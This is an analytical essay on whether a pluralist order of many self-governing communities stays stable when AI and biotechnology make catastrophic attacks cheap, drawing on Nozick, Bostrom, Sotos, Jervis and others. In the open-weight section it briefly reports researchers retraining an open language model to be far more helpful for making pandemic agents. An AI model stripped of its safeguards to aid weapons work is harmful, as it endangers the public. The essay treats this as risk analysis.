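# Stability of rule-based pluralist orders when AI makes catastrophic offense cheap

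## What a rule-based pluralist order is, and what would make it stable

A rule-based pluralist order is a political arrangement in which many self-governing communities each live by their own values and share only a short list of rules against harming one another. A community can be anything from a small association to a state. The best-known version of the idea is the "framework" that the American philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Some political thinkers now propose such an order for the world after advanced AI, but the same technology could give a single community the means to devastate everyone.

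Suppose a framework of 200 communities, made up of religious settlements, cooperatives, cities and a few large states, has kept the peace for decades. Then one community of a few thousand people starts building something that could kill everyone, such as an engineered virus or a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) that its makers cannot control. If it succeeds, it will be a capable community, meaning one able to cause a catastrophe that reaches beyond its own members. So far it has attacked nobody, and its members joined freely. The other 199 can use force now against people who have broken no rule, or wait until the community does harm, when there may be no one left to respond.

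### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick started from how different people are. He thought it incredible that one kind of society could be best for everyone, and more incredible still that anyone already knew enough to describe it. He therefore proposed that people be free to found communities, recruit members, try out a way of life and leave if it disappointed them, rather than follow a blueprint. Communities that could not keep their members would change or disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* treats this as a discovery procedure, a way of finding out by trial which communities suit which people. The communities need not be liberal. A commune may insist on equal sharing and a religious settlement may restrict what its members read, so long as membership is voluntary and members can leave.

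The communities are subject to, at most, a central authority with narrow duties. It stops one community from invading another, settles disputes that they cannot settle peacefully, and protects each person's right to leave. Nozick did not say what form this authority should take, and he did not address how to control one strong enough to carry out these duties. He did grant that real communities affect one another and would therefore need foreign relations and self-defense.

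The authority acts only on conduct. Nozick expected some utopians to be "imperialistic", meaning ready to force everyone into their own pattern of life. Ralf Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that the framework has room even for them. They may found a community, run it by their own principles and keep their ambitions, provided they do not act on them against outsiders. This tolerance carries little risk when conquest takes an army, since the neighbors can see an army gathering, but it carries much more when a laboratory is enough.

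The rules against harm are what Nozick called side-constraints, limits on what anyone may do to others that hold whatever good would come of breaking them. Suppose W is about to murder X, Y and Z, and A can prevent it only by killing B, who has done nothing. A side-constraint limits A's own conduct, so A may not kill B even though that would mean one murder instead of three, and the three murders are W's wrong. Nozick's reason was that persons are separate. Each has one life to lead, and there is no larger social being for whom one person's loss is made up by another's gain. The framework's authority is under the same limit and may not sacrifice an innocent community to save the other 199. Nozick left open whether side-constraints still hold when keeping them would lead to what he called "catastrophic moral horror", and the loss of 199 communities may be such a case.

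Nozick also held that the framework is equivalent to the minimal state, which only protects people against violence, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2012), in *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia*, denies this, arguing that a state will never be merely a framework. It will need taxes, which communities that produce little surplus may not survive. It will also have to decide how easy leaving should be, and it will have the force to restructure society in its own interests. He concludes that anarchy would suit Nozick's utopia better.

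The point about taxes is the weakest of these, because on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Nozick's minimal state levies none, even to pay for protection. People may try to free-ride at their own risk. That reading creates a problem in the case of the 200, because protection against something that could kill everyone covers even those who don't pay for it. Each community therefore has a reason to let the others pay.

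Natural Rights Libertarian's blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* defends Nozick. It argues that he claimed only that people who generally respect one another's rights could get from anarchy to a minimal state by permissible steps, and that the bad record of actual states does not refute this. It adds that no known territory enjoys an orderly anarchy that respects rights. This may well save Nozick's argument about legitimacy, but it does less for stability, which depends on how actual authorities and communities behave. The worry Kukathas raises gets worse once the authority has to be strong enough to stop a capable community. His own alternative, anarchy, is no better, since the 199 would have to improvise.

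### Harm that nobody can repair

The framework assumes that the harm one community can do to others is limited, and that the others can stop it or repair it afterwards. A border raid fits this assumption well. The authority drives out the raiders, returns what they took and punishes them, which discourages other communities from raiding.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick in one chapter allows people to cross some of the boundaries set by others' rights, even without consent, if they fully compensate everyone affected. Where compensation is impossible, as it is for killing, they need consent. A community therefore cannot justify a project that could kill everyone by offering compensation. But the prohibition alone gives little protection, because after such a harm there would be no victim to compensate, no court to hear the case and no survivor for punishment to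 deter. Protection depends on what other communities do beforehand, and it is a hard question within Nozick's own theory whether side-constraints allow them to use force against a community that has so far only created a risk.

The argument from discovery has the same problem. Trial and error can find good communities because people survive the bad ones, so members can leave and outsiders can learn from what happened. Nobody learns from an experiment that kills everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the framework is also a discovery procedure at a second level, where peaceful communities find out "how, if at all, they can cooperate" to protect themselves from imperialists. They could survive a few defeats by raiders while they learned, but their first defense against a community capable of catastrophic attack might have to succeed.

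### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the main theoretical work on technologies that would make such harm easy to cause. It begins with an alternate history that Bostrom calls "easy nukes".

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, would have been enough. In that world, Szilard sees the danger and wants secrecy, but he can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. If the government shuts down university physics, the physicists who lose their jobs speculate about the reason, and some guess correctly. Scientists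 abroad make the discovery independently. A ban on the materials would have to cover metal, which civilization can't do without, or glass, which is scattered everywhere.

In the optimistic version of the story, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities. The survivors live without electricity or glass, and face informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too broken for anyone to build another bomb. Cities are destroyed in both versions even though there is a rule against it and nearly everyone follows it.

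Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a drop in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. He deliberately sets the bar below extinction because he thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent occasional region-wide destruction. In a framework of 200 equally large communities, the loss of 30 would reach the population threshold even if the other 170 survived.

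The semi-anarchic default condition has three features, and a framework has them to different degrees:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping a forbidden act before anyone carries it out. States cannot make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. Between communities, a framework has this feature by design. Its authority responds to aggression and has no standing warrant to look inside a community that has attacked nobody. (Inside its own borders a community may police its members as closely as they will put up with.)
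2. Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, least of all where vital security interests are at stake. How far a framework has this feature depends on who is right about the minimal state. Nozick's version includes one piece of global governance, against invasion, and deliberately little beyond it. The anarchic version that Kukathas prefers lacks even that.
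3. Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual. A framework has this feature by design and without qualification, because its whole purpose is to give people with different aims room to pursue them.

Free association might even make the last feature more dangerous. Nozick seems to assume that the people within each community will be like-minded and that the differences will be between communities, an assumption the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as puzzling and unnecessary. If he was right, people with apocalyptic motives could gather in one place and pool their skills, instead of living scattered among neighbors who would be likely to notice and object. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in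 1995, was close to being such a community. Bostrom cites it as a group that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, modeled on "easy nukes", a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Ease and destructiveness trade off against each other. If five semi-skilled people, a group almost any community in the framework could spare, need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape. If the same year of work let them release a germ that kills billions, he expects that civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

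In a Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", powerful actors can devastate civilization, and their situation gives them an incentive to do it even if their motives are ordinary. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which missile submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whoever strikes first destroys the other side and comes through almost unscathed. In Type-2b, or "worse global warming", no single actor can do much damage, but a great many have an incentive to do a little, and the total is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that the world faces 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. An authority that watches only for aggression would be poorly equipped to prevent this, because no community does anything that looks like an attack.

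In Type-0, "surprising strangelets", a technology has a hidden risk, and discovering the technology leads by default to inadvertent devastation. The name comes from an imagined physics experiment that sets off a runaway conversion of ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Bostrom also requires that the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated, because they believed the benefits outweighed the harms.

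He regards the truth of the hypothesis as "an open question", though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. If it is true, that would not mean civilization is doomed. He sees limited promise in restricting technology or in making people's motives more uniform, and a framework that made motives more uniform would no longer be a framework. The remaining options are much stronger preventive policing, up to worldwide surveillance, and much stronger global governance.

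### Two meanings of stability, and three routes to catastrophe

On Bader's reconstruction, Nozick calls an association stable when none of its members can imagine another lasting association that they would rather belong to. All 200 communities could be stable in this sense, and one of them could still destroy the rest.

Stability of the order as a whole can mean two other things. An order is self-enforcing if no community gains by breaking the rules, and resilient if it survives when some community breaks them anyway. An order can have either property without the other. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each strike back after a nuclear attack, largely because neither could hope to find all of the other's missile submarines. Neither had much to gain any longer by starting a war, so the arrangement was roughly self-enforcing. But it was not resilient, because a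 war that began anyway would have been ruinous. A league of walled towns that raid one another every summer would be resilient but not self-enforcing, since the towns gain by breaking the rules and the league survives the raids.

How useful each property is depends on how the catastrophe would come about. One route is malice, as in "easy nukes". Self-enforcement is little use against it, because members of the apocalyptic residual will act even if they suffer greatly for it, so threatening retaliation is unlikely to deter them. Only resilience, or stopping them in time, protects everyone else.

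Fear is a second route to attack. In its pure form, "safe first strike", a community with no wish to hurt anyone attacks because it expects to be attacked. Self-enforcement matters a great deal here, because a frightened community has much less reason to strike first if doing so brings no advantage.

The third route is accident or misjudgment. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield about 6 megatons, and between 4 and 8. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in its fuel would contribute to the reaction. The other contributed more, the yield was 15 megatons, and fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Incentives to keep the rules could not have corrected that calculation, and they would not stop a community that sincerely believes its project is safe.

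In practice, fear and misjudgment may be hard to separate. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Bostrom counts this as a Type-2a vulnerability, because better coordination would have prevented it. A community that rushes out an untested AI because it suspects a neighbor of doing the same is in much the same position.

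## How risk grows with the number of communities that can cause a catastrophe

Malice, fear and misjudgment may each be very unlikely in any one community and still be likely somewhere. Suppose that N communities are capable of causing a catastrophe, that each has the same probability p of causing one in a given year, for whatever reason, and that what one community does has no bearing on what the others do. A community gets through the year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all N of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The annual hazard for the whole order, meaning the probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe within the year, is therefore

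1 − (1 − p)^N

If all 200 communities in the framework are capable and p is 0.1 percent a year, each would cause one catastrophe in a thousand years on average, far less often than most states fight ordinary wars. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would still be about 18 percent. Over ten years, or 2,000 community-years, it would reach about 86 percent. Keeping it under 1 percent for a century would require a p near 5 in 10 million, or one catastrophe per community every two million years.

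| Capable communities | Yearly chance for each | Someone acts within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 86% | over 99.99% |
| 200 | 1 in 2 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The hazard is close to N × p when that product is small, so two capable communities over a century are as dangerous as 200 over a single year. The risk also depends much more on the average p than on the p of a typical community. If 199 communities would never cause a catastrophe and the other has a 20 percent chance of doing so this year, the total risk is slightly higher than if all 200 had a 0.1 percent chance. Inspectors who visited a few dozen of these communities at random would probably miss the dangerous one.

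N should count everyone who can act alone, and these people may far outnumber the communities. If fifty members of a community could each release an engineered virus without help or permission, that community adds fifty to N unless it watches them.

### When communities act alike

Real communities follow the same news, fear the same rivals and may run the same AI models, so independence is a strong assumption. As long as p stays the same, dropping that assumption mostly lowers the hazard. The chance that at least one of the 200 communities acts in a given year would be 0.1 percent if they always acted together, and 20 percent if no two ever acted in the same year. The 18 percent for independent communities is close to the top of that range.

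For a case in between, suppose that catastrophes happen only in crisis years, which come once a century on average, and that each community has a 10 percent chance of causing one in a crisis year. The average p is still 0.1 percent. In a crisis year, at least one community will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, so the annual hazard is the chance of a crisis, 1 percent. The risk over ten years is then about 10 percent instead of 86 percent, and the risk over a century is 63 percent instead of near-certainty.

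This is less comforting than it looks because about 20 communities would act in a crisis year, not just one. That makes no difference if a single catastrophe kills everyone, but an order that could survive one attack might not survive 20 together. Behavior can also be contagious, which raises p. Bostrom points out that after one attack in the "easy nukes" world, even people who had never thought of such attacks would know they were an option. A calculation that uses the old p would then understate the hazard.

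Uncertainty about p works like correlation, because all the communities share the same true value. Suppose p is either zero or 0.2 percent, with even odds. The average is again 0.1 percent, and the first-year hazard is about 16 percent, but the ten-year risk is 49 percent, and the cumulative risk can never exceed 50 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would cut the probability that p is 0.2 percent from 50 percent to about 2 percent. (If the catastrophe would have killed everyone, it is disputable how much such a record shows, because nobody would have survived to observe a different one.) This evidence counts only for years in which the communities were already able to cause a catastrophe. Decades of peace among communities that could only raid one another's borders are very weak evidence about what they would do with an engineered virus.

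### Sotos's model of biotechnology and survival

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the same formula to whole civilizations. He asked how long they last once biotechnology gives many individuals the power to end them, and whether this could explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. In his model, E is the number of entities (individuals, coalitions or states) that control a means of ending civilization, and P is the yearly probability that a given entity sets it off, whether from hatred, folly or bad design. The model assumes that the entities act independently, the means never fails, and the first use ends the civilization. A civilization then survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey), and its median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. For the 200 communities at 0.1 percent each, the median is three and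 a half years.

Sotos sets E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how large E could become, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 585,000 articles, with more than 1.5 million author names. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more articles. He suggests that a few innovations could quickly give 10,000 people the means to end civilization. If each had a one in 10 million chance per year of doing so, the total risk would reach 1 percent after ten years, and civilization's median survival time would be about 700 years.

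In his most worrying scenario, hospitals learn to treat cancer with viruses designed for each patient, and a million people engineer viruses every working day. Keeping the ten-year risk down to 1 percent would then require a P below one in a billion, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". If E, the number of entities, grows by 1 percent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

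Sotos concludes that the median survival time for human civilization is decades to centuries. His estimate is weakest on P, for which he has no data. With E at 180,000, a P of one in 10 million gives a median of 39 years, and a P of one in a billion gives nearly 4,000. E is also only a proxy, because it counts authors, and Sotos grants that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. He also holds that letting P vary around its mean can only shorten survival. This is right if P varies between entities, since one person who studies biology in order to end civilization adds more risk than thousands of harmless colleagues. But uncertainty about a rate that everyone shares raises the chance of surviving, as in the example where p was either zero or 0.2 percent.

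### The unilateralist's curse

Risk can grow with the number of communities even when all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that each of the twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols. Each considers whether this would be good for the world. Nineteen decide against it, but the most optimistic nation goes ahead and cools the planet, in effect deciding for all twenty.

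In their model, a project has the same true value for everybody, but nobody knows it. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and an agent goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. For a harmful project, p is the probability that one agent's error is large enough to make the project look beneficial, and the probability that someone goes ahead is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the project's true value is one standard deviation of those errors below zero. A single agent gets it wrong 16 percent of the time. The chance that someone goes ahead is about half with four agents and nearly 100 percent with 200 communities. If the project were so harmful that a single community would misjudge it only about once in 300 times, the chance that at least one of the 200 would go ahead would still be about half.

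Bostrom and colleagues give historical examples. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and one grazier, Thomas Austin, did so, thinking that a few would do little harm. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. Then staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy was fueling the Cold War. Publishing such information can itself raise N, whether or not it is justified.

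Under their proposed "principle of conformity", someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. Sharing evidence may be enough. If it isn't, each agent can allow for the likelihood that it is the most optimistic member of the group and set a higher bar for acting. In one version of the model, this bar rises from zero for a lone agent to one standard deviation for a group of four. Agents can also keep their own opinion but leave the decision to a majority vote, or even to an arbitrarily chosen member, such as the tallest. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could settle its safety together, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975.

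The three authors raise the obvious objection themselves, that much progress came from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with the same access. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier ages may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse happened to push them in the right direction.

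This remedy is harder to apply to a framework than to a group of scientists. The model assumes one true value that everyone would agree on if they knew enough, but the communities differ about what is good, so they might still disagree after sharing all their evidence. They also joined a framework in large part to avoid voting on one another's projects. Voting only on projects that could destroy outsiders would restrict them less, though somebody would have to decide which projects those are. Requiring every community to agree to a ban would create the same curse in reverse, because the community that thinks worst of the ban would decide. With 200 communities able to block it, even a very good ban would probably fail.

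### Why a smaller apocalyptic residual helps so little

If N is hard to reduce, the order could try to reduce p. In the basic model, halving p from 0.1 to 0.05 percent cuts the annual risk of catastrophe from 18 to about 10 percent. The ten-year risk falls only from 86 to 63 percent, and a catastrophe within a century remains almost certain. Halving p therefore reduces risk by the largest proportion where the risk is already small.

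Bostrom has another reason to expect little from this approach when the danger comes from the apocalyptic residual. He thinks halving the residual might reduce Type-1 risk (the "easy nukes" kind) by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows in advance how many people it would take to devastate civilization with a given technology. Killing 15 percent of the world's population, his threshold, would take more than a thousand users if each can kill a million people, but only two if each can kill a billion. He therefore suggests treating each order of magnitude for the number of people required as about equally likely.

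To see where Bostrom's figure could come from, suppose the residual has 8,000 members, about one in a million of the world's population, and all of them get the technology. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if it takes between 4,000 and 8,000 people to cause it. If it takes fewer, the remaining 4,000 are enough. If the number needed is between 1 and 8,000, and each factor of ten is equally likely, there is about an 8 percent chance that it is above 4,000, so halving the residual removes about 8 percent of the risk. Bostrom makes an exception for a technology's first years, when only specialists in a certain type of laboratory can use it and screening those few people could help a lot.

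Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that membership of the residual can change and that policy should look at what puts people in it. He blames totalitarianism. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković recommends anti-totalitarian deradicalization and warns that heavier surveillance and policing could radicalize more people. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect. By Bostrom's reasoning, even a program that halved the residual would achieve little, and a crackdown that doubled it would add only about 8 percent to the risk.

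### Cheaper training and open models

N, the number of communities that can cause a catastrophe, rises as knowledge spreads and the means become cheaper. For AI, the cost of training is the easiest part to track. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. It uses three families of LLaMA models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much capability rises with additional computation. It attributes any further improvement at the frontier to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars now would cost about $28 million after two years, which many cities could pay, and less than $5 million after three.

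Better hardware lowers the cost further. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, which reduces the two-year figure to about $16 million. But the sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold a year, depending on the model family, so the billion-dollar run might cost anywhere from $400,000 to the full $1 billion after two years. An older estimate of threefold a year gives about $110 million before any gain from hardware.

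Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, spare everyone but the developer the cost of training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), in a comparison dated December 3, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. The lag may be somewhat longer in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts it at six to seven months, and a British government institute puts it at four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

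These are lags in test scores, which are weak evidence about who could build a weapon. But if a closed model became good enough to guide a few amateurs through building one, the lags suggest how long N would stay small. For some months only the developer and its customers would have access, and the developer could refuse dangerous requests or shut down accounts. Then someone would publish a comparable model, and N would jump to the number of communities with the hardware to run it. Built-in safeguards would not hold them back for long. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026), an essay on the risks of superintelligence, cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to be far more helpful for making pandemic agents.

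Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a dangerous model delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability. He models three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can steal the weights, copy a hosted model's behavior or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders, such as the many people who maintain software, often lack these routes. Opportunists misuse whatever is easy to get. Under restriction, adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random time, which in the baseline averages about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 for defenders. Whenever adversaries are faster than defenders, restriction gives them an advantage in access.

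A release adds less for a group that was likely to find a substitute anyway. Under the baseline rates, which are assumptions, 61 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would have found one within a year, but practically no opportunists would have. Immediate release therefore gives the capability to the other 39 percent of adversaries, the other 50 percent of defenders, and practically all the opportunists. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, and each comes out best under some assumptions.

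In a framework of 200 communities, the few large states resemble the sophisticated adversaries, while most of the small communities are closer to the opportunists. A release would add little to what the states could do, but it might add 190 capable communities. That favors withholding wherever a single user could cause a catastrophe, even if withholding also hurts defenders. The benefit shrinks over time, though, because if training costs fall anything like sixfold each year, small communities will soon be able to train a substitute themselves.

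### Do cheap recipes for mass destruction exist?

Everything so far assumes that the N communities could get the means to cause a catastrophe, and that a few of them would use it. Nielsen thinks it very likely that "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning cheap, easily made technologies that would end humanity. He argues that a deep understanding of nature can always be used for both good and harm. For example, gene therapists need viruses that infect human cells and evade the immune system, and anyone who learns to control those properties can also make a virus more dangerous. Humans, working slowly, have already found dangers in nature that nobody was looking for. A superintelligence might find others ten or a hundred times faster, while many defenses would still depend on institutions that change slowly.

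He would rather ask how vulnerable the world is than whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could not have threatened humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he writes, bioengineering has made "world-changing destruction plausibly available to smaller actors" at much lower cost. He admits that people's intuitions about this depend heavily on their background and that a few examples rarely change them.

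The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs or computers. Many people in technology believe this, but he has yet to see a data series that shows it for any of the three. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the paper on the unilateralist's curse, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons and found a steep rise up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

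Hanson is right that people who say the trend is already under way should provide data, and Nielsen's sequence of dates is a judgment about three moments, not a measurement. But the figures Hanson quotes date from 2018 or before and describe weapons that already existed, so they are poor evidence about the vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns a technology that breaks with the trend. Even if lethality per dollar has stayed flat for a century, a single discovery could still raise it.

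Hanson also worries that reasoning from unlikely extreme cases makes for bad policy, since extreme scenarios of too much government are just as easy to construct. This is a serious objection to particular remedies, but less of a reason to ignore the risk. If a recipe has only a one in ten chance of turning up soon, and each of 200 communities would then have a 0.1 percent yearly chance of using it, the chance of catastrophe within a century is still roughly 10 percent.

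Other critics accept that recipes may exist but expect hardly anyone to use them. Most people who threaten mass destruction want something, so it may be possible to bargain with them. Few people want destruction for its own sake, and they are probably poorly connected and don't often have the skills. Terrible acts already look feasible and some people want to commit them, yet the worst have not happened. Perhaps these acts are harder than they look, the people who attempt them are less competent, or existing precautions work better than expected. These are good reasons to expect a low p, but whether it is low enough depends on N. With 200 communities, the target for a safe century was one act per community in two million years. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. If the 200 communities averaged 5,000 members, they would include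 about one such person. Having few malicious people also doesn't protect against the unilateralist's curse, which can occur without any.

Ćirković criticizes the picture of invention behind the hypothesis. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their color, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Ćirković replies that real technologies come out of long sequences of development and testing, in which each step builds on what engineers already know. It should therefore be possible to map future technologies, much as a good car mechanic knows what each part does and which parts are likely to fail. Society could then identify the black balls and avoid developing them. He grants that the full map is far off, but thinks history gives little support to people who call such tasks impossible.

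Bostrom partly anticipates this. He allows that the balls may differ in texture as well as color, so that inventors get some warning, and he recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. The disagreement is about how much warning to expect. The designers of Castle Bravo had none, though they knew what was in their bomb. A detailed map would also show a malicious community where to look, but even a rough one could give an authority a few years' notice. If that notice came while only a handful of laboratories could use the technology, N would still be small enough for screening to work.

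## First strikes, arms races and retaliation between communities

The more a peaceful community would lose in an attack, the less fear it takes to make it strike first. Suppose two capable communities both prefer peace. One that waits and is attacked loses everything, a loss of 100. One that strikes first removes the danger but loses 20 in casualties, trade and reputation. Striking first therefore has the lower expected loss whenever a community thinks the chance of being attacked is above 20 percent. If it could survive an attack with a loss of only 25, that threshold would rise to 80 percent. The neighbor faces the same choice, so a rumor that makes one side nervous gives the other a reason to be nervous too.

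### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) starts from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together or chase a rabbit alone. Everyone prefers the stag, but a single hunter who leaves his post spoils the hunt, so anyone who doubts the others goes after the rabbit. States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its sea lanes open, but that navy could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw it as an offensive weapon, because a superior German fleet would have let the German army conquer Britain.

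Jervis asked why, given all this, we are not all dead. Part of his answer is that states are much less vulnerable than individual people. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait for clear evidence before it responds, while one that can't has to react to the first ambiguous sign. He therefore expected a world of small states to suffer more from the lack of a common authority than a world of large ones. Most of the 200 communities in the framework are small, and a weapon that could kill everyone would make even the large ones as vulnerable as an individual person.

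Pluralism adds to the problem because communities that split off when they could not live under one another's rules have a great deal to fear from losing. Jervis points out that defeat does less harm when the victor shares the loser's values, so extreme differences in values make conflict worse.

In his account, the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is the offense-defense balance, meaning how much an attacker must invest to succeed relative to what the defender invests. The other is whether outsiders can tell offensive means from defensive ones. A town wall is clearly defensive, but an army is harder to classify because one that can defend a border can usually cross it too.

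The offense-defense balance affects arms races through the cost of offsetting a rival's spending, and crises through whether existing forces do better by attacking or by waiting. In an arms race, if 50 cents of defense offsets each dollar the rival spends on attack, an increase of $100 brings a response of $50, then one of $25, and the race dies out after the two sides have spent about $200 between them. If offsetting each dollar takes $1.50, the tenth increase is about $3,800 and the race has no natural end.

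Jervis combines the two variables into four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive means look alike | Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors, and crises turn into wars. Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it, came close. | The dilemma is milder, and peaceful states can often find compatible policies. Most periods of history are like this. |
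| Outsiders can tell them apart | States can protect themselves without threatening others, but aggression may be easy. A state that deploys offensive weapons gives warning. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. Europe before 1914 would have been like this if its leaders had understood their own technology. |

Europe appears twice because its governments' beliefs about military technology did not match the facts. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded them that the next war would favor whoever attacked first, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. If the armies had known this, Jervis writes, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Such mistakes can also reduce the danger of war. He thinks the 1950s, when nuclear bombers and missiles were vulnerable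 to a first strike, would have been more dangerous if leaders had fully understood that vulnerability.

Communities with laboratories that can engineer viruses would probably start out in the worst of the four cases. Vaccine research requires many of the same skills and organisms as weapons research, so a worried neighbor cannot easily tell which one a laboratory is doing. Releasing a virus may also cost much less than protecting everyone against it.

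Having more capable communities makes a first strike less tempting but creates more opportunities for misunderstanding. If one of 200 capable communities destroys another, it still faces 198 others that saw it attack. A first strike is therefore most tempting when few communities are capable, or when one blow can reach all of them. But 20 capable communities form 190 pairs and 200 form 19,900, and either side of any pair could misread a rumor.

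Fear doesn't explain every conflict. Gavin writes in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. This surprised Gavin, who asked what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War didn't. An order that removed every reason to attack out of fear would still contain rivals who want something from each other.

### Hirshleifer's model of anarchy

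Kukathas would prefer communities to coexist without an authority above them. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, by the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995), models when this is possible for communities that do want something from each other. By anarchy, Hirshleifer means an arrangement where no higher authority controls how the participants take resources or hold on to them. His examples include international politics, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and animal territories. He insists that anarchy differs from chaos because it can settle into a stable pattern.

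Each participant divides its resources between producing things and fighting. A contest success function then says how fighting efforts translate into results. In the standard ratio form, if two communities put F₁ and F₂ into fighting, community 1 ends up with this share of what they are fighting over:

F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

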